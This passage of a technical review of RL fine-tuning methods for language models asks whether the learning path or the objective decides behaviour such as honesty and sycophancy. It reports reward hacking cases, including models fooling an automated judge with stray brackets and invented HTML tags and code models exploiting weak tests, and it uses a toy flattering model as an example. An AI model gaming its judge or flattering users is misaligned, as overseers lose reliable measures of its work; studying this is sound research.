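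Evenly split questions have the most influence on training in GRPO, though dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards reduces their lead over nearly decided ones. In a group of eight responses, the sizes of the advantages add up to 8.0 when four responses are correct and 5.3 when one is. Without the division, the totals are 4.0 and 1.75, so the division lowers the ratio from 2.3 to 1.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore overstates the effect when it concludes that GRPO puts most emphasis on nearly decided questions and very little on evenly split ones.

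Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which every response is right or every response is wrong and replaces them with groups from other prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes this as removing "silent" groups. Every response in these groups has zero advantage, so removing them makes the average update larger without changing the relative weight of different questions. Without a KL penalty, this filter alone comes much closer to changing only the speed of learning than either of GRPO's divisions does.

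### Nobody has yet tested honesty directly

The table applies the three tests from the start of the report to the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Same optimum? | Equal reward and distance? | Behaviour outside training, several seeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC and ordinary RLHF | Same total reward, but PPO may settle elsewhere | Reward compared at equal distance | Judged answer quality; ten seeds for film reviews |
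| RED and ordinary RLHF | Yes | No | Judged answer quality; no spread between seeds |
| Chu's shaping and ordinary RLHF | No | No | Ratings that include honesty and safety; three seeds for benchmarks |
| Razin and colleagues' reward models | No, under a KL penalty | Distance compared at equal true reward | Reward only; three seeds |
| PURE and summed scores | No | No | Mathematics benchmarks |
| GRPO and Dr. GRPO | Only if every question is learnable | No | Accuracy and length |

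None of these studies holds the optimum fixed and then measures honesty, sycophancy or resistance to attack. The nearest evidence comes from another RED experiment, on safety. Li and colleagues trained models on a helpfulness score and a harm score, which they called cost. The reward was half of helpfulness minus cost. RED spread both scores over the tokens as usual, so it left the optimum unchanged. The next table gives the combined reward, calculated from their average scores, and the percentage of responses rated safe, without and with RED.

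| Algorithm and base model | Combined reward | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, LLaMA-7B | 0.50 → 0.65 | 50.3 → 54.9 |
| PPO, LLaMA3-8B | 7.66 → 7.50 | 58.2 → 65.3 |
| RLOO, LLaMA-7B | 0.24 → 0.11 | 44.2 → 37.0 |

Like GRPO, the RLOO algorithm compares responses to the same prompt. In the LLaMA3 row, the combined reward hardly changed, but the model with RED was safer by seven percentage points and less helpful. The path view predicts this kind of difference, which was possible because the objective gave equal weight to a point of helpfulness and a point of harm avoided, so two runs could reach similar totals with different balances between them.

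However, Li and colleagues report one figure per method, with no spread between seeds, and they didn't match the models on distance from the reference model. The safety rating also comes from the same cost evaluation that training optimised, so it is weak evidence of how the models would behave under attack or in an unfamiliar situation.

The result for RLOO is harder to explain. If RLOO compares total rewards, potential-based shaping should leave its updates unchanged, yet the share of safe responses fell by seven points. Either the implementation credited tokens in some other way, or runs of the same recipe can differ by that much, in which case the gain for LLaMA3 could also be chance. GPT-4's evaluation didn't show a fall in safety. Li and colleagues told it to count any harmful response as a loss, and with RED the RLOO model's losses against its starting model fell from 27 to 24.5 per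 cent.

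## Do methods with the same KL-regularised optimum end in the same place?

The KL penalty allows a cleaner test than most changes to rewards or credit, because it gives the training prompts a single best policy that developers can train towards with several methods. If the objective determines a model's final behaviour, all of these methods should produce the same behaviour on those prompts once training has converged.

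### Several strict rounds or one loose one

Suppose a developer trains in rounds with penalty strength β and makes the current model the new reference after each round. If the first round converges, it ends at

π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "equal up to the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one". The second round uses π₁ as its reference, so it ends at

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y)·exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(2r(y)/β)

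After k rounds, the exponent is k·r(y)/β = r(y)/(β/k), so the optimum is the same as for a single round with the original reference and KL strength β/k.

In the essay example, each round at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of flattery by e, about 2.7. The model flatters 20 per cent of the time at the start, then 40, 65 and 83 per cent after one, two and three rounds. Each reset of the reference therefore loosens the penalty, and after many resets almost no penalty is left. To isolate the effect of the path, resetting has to be compared with a schedule that keeps the original reference and lowers the strength to β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third, and so on, so that each round has the same optimum under both methods.

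This only works if every round converges. If each round covers half the distance to its optimum, measured in log-odds, then after two rounds the model with resets flatters 40 per cent of the time and the model on the schedule 47 per cent. Both would have reached 65 per cent if every round had converged.

### The matching schedule falls short

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues ran this comparison on summarising Reddit posts in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A large public reward model stood in for human judges and supplied the "gold" reward. The researchers trained a proxy reward model on pairs of summaries labelled by the gold model, then used GRPO to train language models on the proxy, normally resetting the reference model every 200 updates.

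The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model rated above a human-written one. The GRPO runs without resets used a fixed β.

| Starting model | Before RL | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

These figures compare tuned runs, not runs at equal reward or KL. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues also plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the initial model. No fixed β they tried matched the resets. The β/k schedule did better than a fixed β but not as well as the resets. They show this only as a curve from one model on one task.

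Another plot compares the methods at roughly equal proxy reward. One run used resets with β = 0.3, and the other used a fixed β of 0.06. After 1,200 updates their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. The regularisation wasn't matched exactly, because six rounds at β = 0.3 correspond to a fixed β of 0.05.

The advantage didn't carry over to a second task, AlpacaFarm, in which models follow general instructions and GPT-4.1 Nano judges the answers. The Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters won 17.4 per cent of comparisons when trained with resets and 16.9 per cent with an ordinary KL penalty. The corresponding figures were 27.1 and 27.6 per cent for the 1.5-billion model, and 49.2 and 52.8 per cent for the 3-billion model. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion model, including the reward model, resets did better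 in one of three repetitions.

### A different end point or an unfinished run?

If the run with resets and the run on the schedule had both reached the shared optimum, they would produce the same summaries equally often and earn the same gold reward. The gap in gold reward suggests that at least one of them didn't reach it. A flat reward curve doesn't rule this out, because at β = 0.06 a policy that scores only 0.03 below the maximum can still have a KL divergence of 0.5 from the optimum.

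When Ackermann and colleagues allowed more updates per round, the trade-off between KL and gold reward improved, which is also direct evidence that the rounds stopped before convergence. If 200 updates had been enough to converge, extra ones would not have changed where a round ended. They chose 200 because longer rounds needed too much compute.

A second possibility is that the two optima weren't quite the same. The experiments used Dr. GRPO with the standard penalty from a public software library, applied in the loss instead of the reward. GRPO's usual loss penalty pushes the policy as if the KL divergence ran the opposite way, from the reference model to the policy. With that penalty, the algebra above holds only approximately. In the essay example, two converged rounds at 0.5 would end at 67 per cent flattery and one round at 0.25 would end at 65 per cent. The difference is small, but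 it could be larger with more rounds and more possible responses.

To help separate these explanations, a researcher could continue training the final model from the run with resets, using the original reference and strength β/k. If its gold reward fell to the level of the schedule run, the gap was temporary. If both models stayed where they were through long training, then training on the same objective can end in two different places, as the path view predicts. Until someone does this, the experiment shows that the path affects the model a developer gets after a practical amount of training, but not that the effect is permanent.

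### Flat optima and accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage of resets to the flatness of the optimum that training reaches. An optimum is flat if small changes to the parameters barely lower the reward. They argue that at a flat optimum, small changes to the policy's responses also make little difference to the proxy reward. The true reward presumably changes gradually between similar responses, so a proxy that jumps between two of them must be wrong about at least one. A policy at a flat optimum produces fewer such pairs, so the proxy is more accurate on its responses.

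A wrong answer that gets a high score from an automated judge because of its strange formatting is an example of a sharp optimum. Removing a few brackets eliminates the high score, although the answer is no less correct.

In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient was large and the reward rose quickly just after each reset. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the optimum became flatter and the proxy made fewer errors on the policy's own summaries, so the next round started with a more accurate proxy. This fits the account, but these quantities all changed together in one run, so we can't tell whether flatness made the proxy more accurate. Ackermann and colleagues also suggest a simpler reason that resets beat the schedule: the new reference holds the policy near the good region found in the previous round, whereas the schedule keeps pulling the policy back towards the original model.

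To test flatness more directly, they added an explicit penalty for large gradients, called gradient regularisation. Training then maximises

J(φ) − γ·‖∇J(φ)‖²

where φ stands for the model's parameters, J is the average proxy reward, ‖∇J‖ is the length of its gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two shows how to change the parameters so that the gradient shrinks.

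At an exact maximum of J the gradient is zero, so the new penalty is zero too. Gradient regularisation therefore doesn't change which policies are optimal, and comparing it with unregularised training is another way to test whether the path matters. In one set of experiments, Qwen models trained on school-level word problems while a small language model judged whether their answers were correct. The table gives their accuracy on test problems, where a program checked the answers.

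| Model | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The figures for the smaller model are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 3.8 points. Without a penalty, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags.

These large differences in reward hacking between methods with the same best policies don't contradict the objective view. The model that fooled the judge also earned more proxy reward, so it was closer to the optimum. Gradient regularisation helped by keeping the model away from the highest-scoring behaviour. Someone who holds the objective view would expect that behaviour to return with enough further training and would recommend a better judge. The comparison also wasn't perfectly controlled, because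 the regularised runs used a higher learning rate.

When the correctness reward came from a program instead, the differences were smaller. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 57.6 per cent on competition mathematics with gradient regularisation and 54.8 per cent without it. Between updates 250 and 1,000, the unregularised model improved from 87.0 to 87.9 per cent on the easiest group of questions but fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent on the hardest. The regularised model improved on both groups.

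Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model outputs discrete tokens. The theory also requires a measure of distance between responses under which the true reward changes gradually. Such a measure may not exist for mathematics problems, since changing a single digit can make a correct answer wrong. Finally, a proxy can have flat optima that are wrong. Gradient regularisation could then steer a model towards reward hacking, and a small gradient would falsely reassure developers.

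### The KL penalty as early stopping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the first careful study of the penalty, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) concluded that the penalty hardly mattered. They used the same design, with a gold reward model and a smaller proxy trained on the gold model's choices, and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO at several penalty strengths. Gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. A stronger penalty just made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, an effect they call "akin to early stopping".

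Proxy reward, by contrast, was higher at the same KL divergence for policies trained with a penalty than for those trained without one. The formula for the optimum predicts this, because the policy with the highest proxy reward at any given KL divergence is the optimum for some β. Without a penalty, some of the divergence also comes from changes that don't raise proxy reward. The additional proxy reward didn't raise the gold reward, so it presumably came from errors in the proxy.

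Stopping early and adding a penalty therefore produced different policies, even though these had the same gold reward and were equally far from the starting policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) draws this conclusion from the result and points out that the difference affects how a model generalises. The study did not measure this effect.

Gao and colleagues warned that their finding might depend on the training settings, and later work suggests it does. In the summarising experiment with resets, policies at the same distance from the start earned different gold rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty also fails to stop reward hacking when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few responses get enormously inflated scores. Suppose a model gives such a response once in a million times and the proxy scores it at 1,000. Raising its probability to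 1 per cent adds about 10 to the average proxy reward but produces a KL divergence of only 0.08.

This is also a reason to be careful with the test of equal distance. Two models with equal reward and equal KL can still differ in honesty, because KL divergence adds up all changes, whether or not they matter. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL, and they advise against using KL to compare how far different algorithms have optimised.

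Newer methods try to limit overoptimisation without a penalty on the policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) adds a bonus to the reward to hedge against errors in the proxy. The method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. But the bonus changes the objective, so the gain isn't evidence about the effect of the learning path.

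### KLQ and PPO at equal reward and KL

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, compared PPO with their own algorithm, KLQ, on the same penalised objective. KLQ learns an expected-return estimate for each possible next token and ties it to the policy by the formula

Q(s, a) = β·log(π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)) + V(s)

where s is the text so far, a is the next token, and V(s) is the expected-return estimate for the text so far. When training raises Q for a token relative to the others, the formula makes that token more probable. KLQ therefore never needs a separate policy update. Brown and colleagues proved that if each update solves its fitting problem exactly, KLQ takes the same steps as a modified PPO that also penalises moving away from the previous policy.

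They trained Pythia-1B models with both algorithms to write summaries and single replies in a dialogue. Final rewards were similar. When they varied β and plotted reward against KL divergence, the curves for the two algorithms were also similar, and most of the differences looked like noise.

GPT-4o mini then compared the models' outputs on 32 prompts per task, with each pair shown in both orders. It preferred KLQ's outputs at every penalty strength on both tasks. If both algorithms had reached the optimum, KLQ's win rate would have been close to 50 per cent.

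This result comes closer than most to evidence that would support the path view, because reward and KL were nearly equal and a separate judge still found a difference. But it is weak evidence. Even if all 64 verdicts at one penalty strength were independent, an 80 per cent confidence interval around an even score would extend about 8 percentage points each way. They weren't independent, since each prompt appeared twice, and the same 32 prompts were used at every strength. Brown and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and lacked the computing power for many repeats. In addition, the judge rated general quality, so a difference in length or style could explain its preference.

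### DPO and online RL

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known alternative to PPO for the same objective. It rearranges the formula for the optimum so that the policy itself implies a reward, and then trains the policy on pairs of responses as if it were a reward model. For a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋, the loss is

−log σ( β·log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β·log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] )

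where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In theory, DPO and PPO share an optimum if the preferences follow the standard statistical model, the pairs cover every response and the network can represent the best policy.

Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs, and its loss depends only on those responses. Suppose the two responses in a pair each start with a probability of 20 per cent. If the preferred one falls to 10 per cent and the rejected one to 1 per cent, the loss falls, but 29 per cent of the probability has moved to responses that the data doesn't cover. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes this problem in a narrow task, where DPO with a small β stopped producing correctly formatted outputs on unfamiliar prompts. GRPO trains on responses sampled from the model, so it penalised those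 that broke the format.

Fixed labels cause a further mismatch. If people prefer one response 70 per cent of the time, DPO's best policy reflects that 70 per cent. But if the dataset contains the pair only once, or a reward model always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred, the loss keeps falling however far the policy widens the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* for a different condition, that the two methods are equivalent only if the best RLHF policy gives the preferred response more often than the rejected one. This seems too strict. Suppose the starting model is rude 20 times as often as it is polite, politeness earns 1 more point of reward, and β is 0.5. The best RLHF policy is still rude about 2.7 times as often as it is polite. If the labels follow the statistical model,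 DPO's loss is lowest at the same odds. The two methods have different optima when the labels are fixed, whichever response the best RLHF policy gives more often.

In most experiments, DPO on fixed pairs does worse. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), Tang and colleagues (2024) showed that offline methods, which train on fixed data, lose more quality than online ones as the policy moves away from the reference. Poor data coverage and quality couldn't convincingly explain the gap.

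In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often DPO received fresh responses from the current model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and, separately, on general instructions. The table gives accuracy on the Math500 mathematics problems and scores on two instruction benchmarks judged by a language model.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
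|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, fresh responses every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, fresh responses every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Most of the improvement over fixed pairs came from using fresh responses, not from replacing DPO's loss with GRPO's. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports that DPO with new responses generated between rounds consistently beats DPO on fixed pairs. *RL's Razor* likewise found that learning from the model's own responses was the deciding factor.

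The two online methods were about equally accurate in mathematics, but DPO was 8 points ahead on AlpacaEval and GRPO was 4 points ahead on Arena-Hard. These gaps could mean that the methods taught different habits of answering, but Lanchantin and colleagues didn't match the models on reward or KL. They compared models at similar lengths of training and picked the checkpoint with the best reward. They also labelled the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, which means the two methods no longer have the same optimum, and some of their DPO set-ups updated the reference model during training. The comparison shows which recipe works better, but it doesn't test whether methods with the same optimum produce the same model.

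Even with perfect data, a network may be unable to represent the best policy, so methods with the same optimum can produce different approximations of it. Lambert explains that RL in effect minimises the KL divergence from the policy to the optimum, which gives little weight to responses that the policy rarely produces. RL can therefore concentrate on one kind of good answer and neglect another. DPO weights errors according to the pairs in its data, so it can neglect different kinds of good answer.

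### Very small penalties and none at all

Some developers still use the penalty in RLVR. Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi K2 among the models trained with it, and GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among those trained without it. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several projects that got better performance without the penalty. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), however, found that removing the penalty or changing its strength moved a vision-language model's average accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

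In theory, even a tiny KL penalty matters. With right-or-wrong rewards, many policies are always correct, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty implicitly selects one of them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that without the penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. In the earlier example of confident and doubtful answers, the optimum with the penalty is a 75 to 25 split, while plain policy gradient reached 95 to 4.

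In practice, a run with a very small penalty would look much the same as one without. At β = 0.001, the model also reaches about 95 and 4 per cent first, because the reward outweighs the penalty. The penalty pulls it back towards 75 and 25 only later. With exact gradients and small steps, getting even halfway back takes more than a hundred times as long as learning the task did. The objective has a definite optimum, but a developer who stops training when accuracy levels off will stop long before the model reaches it.

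A somewhat larger penalty can keep training stable. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for signs of confidence and found that a penalty of 0.005 slowed their collapse into overconfidence. In *ARMOR* (2026), a model trained without a penalty soon got worse at competition mathematics, while one trained with a penalty of 1.0 remained stable but stayed too close to its starting point to improve. In both comparisons, changing the penalty changes the objective as well as the path.

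*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the path. Its GRPO runs penalised distance from the policy that generated the current batch of responses, not from a fixed starting model. This penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing, so it slows each step without moving the optimum. When the reward came only at the end of a response, removing the penalty made GRPO collapse, and errors increased during training. The networks in that experiment were trained from scratch, and the failure was obvious from their scores.

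## Do fine-tuning runs end in separate regions of parameter space?

The path view often relies on the idea that early updates can trap runs in separate basins of parameter space. Researchers test for this by mixing the parameters of two trained models and checking whether the mixtures still perform the task.

### Looking for a barrier

If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of two trained models, then for any a between 0 and 1 a researcher can build the mixture

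θ(a) = (1 − a)·θ₁ + a·θ₂

by averaging each parameter separately. At a = 0 this is the first model, at a = 1 the second, and at a = 0.5 the point halfway between them. The researcher then measures the loss of several mixtures. A barrier exists if the loss along the way rises above the weighted average of the losses at the two ends, and its height is the largest excess. Models with no barrier between them are linearly connected, and researchers usually say that they share a basin.

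A tiny network can illustrate this with the quiz in which the user's suggestion is always right. The network has one channel for its own calculation and another for the user's suggestion. Each channel passes its number through two multipliers, and the network adds the results. In the calculating model, both multipliers are 1 in the calculation channel and 0 in the suggestion channel. In the agreeing model, these values are swapped. When the user asks for 17 × 6 and suggests 102, both models answer 102. In the model halfway between them, all four multipliers are 0.5, so each channel contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 102 = 25.5 and the answer is 51. The two models are therefore separated by a barrier, since both answer the quiz perfectly but the halfway model gets it wrong.

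If each channel has one multiplier instead of two, the halfway model answers 0.5 × 102 + 0.5 × 102 = 102. There is then no barrier, although one endpoint model still calculates and the other still agrees with the user. The test can also find a barrier between models that give the same answers. In the network with two multipliers per channel, changing both calculation multipliers from 1 to −1 leaves every answer the same, because the signs cancel. But halfway between these two models, both calculation multipliers are 0, so every answer is 0.

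Real networks have many such symmetries. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change the output. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that linear connections often appear once researchers correct for symmetries. Symmetries matter less for models fine-tuned from the same starting model, because their neurons begin in the same arrangement. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear connection typically requires either shared early training or deliberately realigning the neurons. RL runs from one model share all of pretraining, so we should expect most of them to be connected. But *Task Vector Descent* (2026) warns that this doesn't guarantee that any two fine-tuned models can be safely combined.

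### A hundred copies of BERT

Experiments on BERT, a language model from 2018, supported the idea that fine-tuning runs can end in separate basins. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top. On new sentence pairs of the same kind, every copy got between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent right.

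McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The first sentence does not imply the second, but a model that only checks whether the words match will judge that it does. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent across the models and averaged 19 per cent. The researchers suggested that the loss has many equally attractive minima and that small chance differences in training determine which one a run reaches.

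Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, interpolated between these copies, using the five that did best on the word-matching test and the five that did worst. Models within each group were well connected, but the loss on the original task rose along lines between the groups. Across the larger set, they found two clusters, one of models that relied on matching words regardless of order and one of models that were sensitive to sentence structure. They also found clusters in two other tasks, judging whether questions are paraphrases and whether sentences are grammatical. A model's cluster was a much better predictor of how it generalised than the flatness of its optimum, the property that Ackermann and colleagues link to reward accuracy.

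The clusters remained after longer training. In the paraphrase task, some models near the boundary drifted into the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly settled there. Proponents of the path view use the word "basin" for regions that behave this way. However, the two clusters differed somewhat in their scores on ordinary test data, and models near the boundary behaved a little like models in the other cluster.

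All of this was supervised training, so the results show that separate basins can occur in fine-tuning, but not that they occur in RL.

### The same test after RL

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, applied the test to a model trained with GRPO and compared it with one trained with evolution strategies. The latter method makes randomly altered copies of a model, scores them and moves the parameters towards the higher-scoring alterations. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in turn, without a KL penalty. Their objectives are similar but not identical, because evolution strategies maximise the average reward of the altered copies, while GRPO gives some questions more weight than others.

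| Measure | Original model | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles, trained alone (%) | 20.5 | 75.1 | 74.5 |
| General knowledge after all four tasks (%) | 77.5 | 73.8 | 78.3 |
| Instruction following after all four tasks (%) | 79.7 | 81.9 | 78.4 |
| Size of parameter change after all four tasks | – | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The two updates pointed in almost unrelated directions, and one was 94 times as large as the other. Yet Hoy and colleagues found no significant barrier between the two models after any of the four tasks, and mixtures of the models often matched or outperformed both. They argue that most directions in parameter space hardly affect performance on the trained tasks. Evolution strategies drift far along these directions at random, while GRPO barely moves along them, so performance changes little along most of the line between the two models.

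Those directions can still matter for other tasks. General knowledge scores fell by 3.7 points with evolution strategies and rose by 0.8 with GRPO, so models in the same basin can perform differently on tasks they weren't trained on. The size of the difference is uncertain because accuracy on some of the trained tasks had a standard deviation of seven or eight points across seeds.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, interpolated between models with different tendencies to exploit a reward. They trained models to write programs and rewarded each program that passed a set of tests. A loose reward used only tests with short inputs, which slow programs can pass, while a strict reward used all the tests. In one comparison, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model with three seeds for each reward. The models solved almost the same share of all problems, 61.7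 per cent with the loose reward and 61.6 per cent with the strict one. But on hard problems, 17.3 per cent of the loosely rewarded models' programs ran out of time or memory, compared with 8.7 per cent of the strictly rewarded models' programs. The strictly rewarded models wrote programs that crashed or gave wrong answers 49.0 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for the loosely rewarded models.

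Along the line in parameter space from a loosely rewarded model to a strictly rewarded one, the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat, while incorrect programs gradually replaced slow ones. Zheng and colleagues extended the line past the strictly rewarded model and got fewer slow programs than strict training had produced. So there need not be a barrier between a model that exploits its reward and one that does so less. Because the two rewards have different optima, though, this doesn't show that the learning path shaped the habit of writing slow programs.

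*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp barrier between two fine-tuned models, but by the definition above there is hardly any. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on fixed solutions with several methods, including DPO and RIFT, a form of imitation that takes rewards into account. On the line from the RIFT model to the DPO model, the loss rose from 2.25 to 3.82 halfway and 8.64 at the DPO end. The average of the two ends is about 5.4, well above the loss at the halfway point. The loss is also a poor guide to how well the DPO model works, because it measures the probability the model gives to the bare answer immediately after the question, whereas the DPO model writes long working first. Despite its high loss, the DPO model solved the most school-level problems of the six models compared.

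The same study compared two ordinary imitation runs with different random seeds. At a low learning rate, their updates had a cosine similarity of 0.07, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, but the loss at the midpoint between the two models was only 0.004 higher. So different update directions are not evidence of different basins. Nikolich and colleagues also trained a model with ordinary GRPO, on its own responses, but report no interpolation for it.

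### Merging RL runs

Developers who merge models carry out a rougher version of this test. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train five specialists from one model, one each for mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and tool use. They then added 60 per cent of each specialist's parameter change to the original model. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average score was 57.0 before training, 63.9 for the specialists in their own subjects and 63.7 for the merged model. The merged model beat the mathematics specialist on both mathematics benchmarks, but it kept only a little over half of the instruction-following specialist's gain on the harder instruction-following test.

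RL runs also seem to merge better than supervised ones. In one comparison in *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), merging lowered instruction-following scores by 28.7 per cent for supervised models and by 0.3 to 2.6 per cent for RL models, across three algorithms. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's working model that was merged from three GRPO runs and made occasional formatting errors afterwards. These results would be hard to explain if there were high barriers between RL runs. But the merged models had learned different tasks, so merging them doesn't test whether two runs on the same task have found different solutions.

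Some RL runs end with very different scores. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports results from three seeds of an 8-billion-parameter agent trained with an additional prediction loss. Two ended with no successes, while the third reached a success rate of 85 per cent. The paper calls these outcomes attractors, but the difference in scores doesn't show whether a barrier separates the runs in parameter space.

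### Small and predictable changes

RL fine-tuning may produce few barriers because it changes a model so little. The weights of a layer form a matrix, and training adds another matrix to it. The added matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in the layer's input and adds one pattern to its output. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest piece of each added matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full change and added it to the original model. The result had on average 99.17 per cent of the fully trained model's reasoning accuracy. The study covered 8 models and 7 algorithms according to the paper's abstract, but 13 and 10 according to its introduction.

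The figure of over 99 per cent is a ratio of final accuracies, although the abstract describes it as the share of the gains recovered. If RL raised accuracy from 40 to 50 per cent, a model with 99 per cent of the final accuracy would score 49.5 per cent and have 95 per cent of the gain. The result is still striking for a single piece per matrix, and neither supervised fine-tuning nor distillation (training on another model's outputs) showed the same pattern.

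The largest piece also changed almost linearly during training, so Cai and colleagues could project it forward. When they trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO, average accuracy was 46.3 per cent after 40 per cent of the run. Projecting from that point gave 53.3 per cent, and the full run reached 53.4. The projection was less exact with GRPO, giving 49.4 per cent compared with 51.5 for the full run. *PRISM* (2026) also found that most of the parameter change in RL came in the first 200 to 400 of 960 steps.

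RL updates are also sparse, a finding that Cai and colleagues credit to Mukherjee and colleagues (2025). In the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, GRPO changed about 88 per cent of the parameters by no more than 0.00001. Those parameters did not necessarily stay fixed, because the threshold is close to the typical size of a change. If the same total change had followed a bell curve across all 4 billion parameters, about 47 per cent of them would still have fallen below the threshold. The changes are therefore concentrated, but less so than the 88 per cent figure suggests.

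Given this regularity, a typical run probably doesn't move through many distant regions before settling. This doesn't show that different runs end in the same region, because Cai and colleagues fitted each line within a single run. Nikolich and colleagues trained one model with GRPO and another with DAPO from the same start, and the two updates had a cosine similarity of −0.16. The models solved 93.7 and 93.3 per cent of school-level problems, but the original model already solved 94.0 per cent, so both updates may reflect little learning.

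A straight path is compatible with all three views. If a run's direction is largely fixed in the first few hundred steps, the cause could be the reward, the starting model or the first few responses the run samples. In the small experiment, the fact that eight seeds settled on one token suggests that the cause was the starting model.

A small change in parameters can cause a large change in behaviour. GRPO raised accuracy on arithmetic puzzles from about 20 to 75 per cent with an update one eighty-seventh the size of the one from evolution strategies, which had much the same effect. A single piece of a matrix could in principle detect that the user has suggested an answer and add a signal that makes the model repeat it, which would turn the calculating model into the agreeing one. Cai and colleagues measured only reasoning accuracy, so the pieces they discarded could contain changes in honesty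 or flattery.

The programs experiment suggests that such differences need not lie in one direction. Zheng and colleagues found that the ten largest components of the difference between their loosely and strictly rewarded models made up only 10 to 19 per cent of its squared size in each layer. The change was spread almost evenly across the layers, but swapping just the middle half of them transferred the whole shift in behaviour.

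### Equal scores and different computation

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, make the same point as the quiz about neural networks in general: equal training performance can hide different computation. They draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. In its Bayesian form, the theory assigns each region of parameter space a probability given the data. The region around a solution w has a cost, the negative logarithm of its unnormalised probability, of roughly

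n·ℓ(w) + λ(w)·log n

where n is the number of training examples, ℓ(w) is the average loss and λ(w) is the local learning coefficient. This coefficient is lower for simpler solutions, which occupy broader regions. The solution with the lower cost is the more probable.

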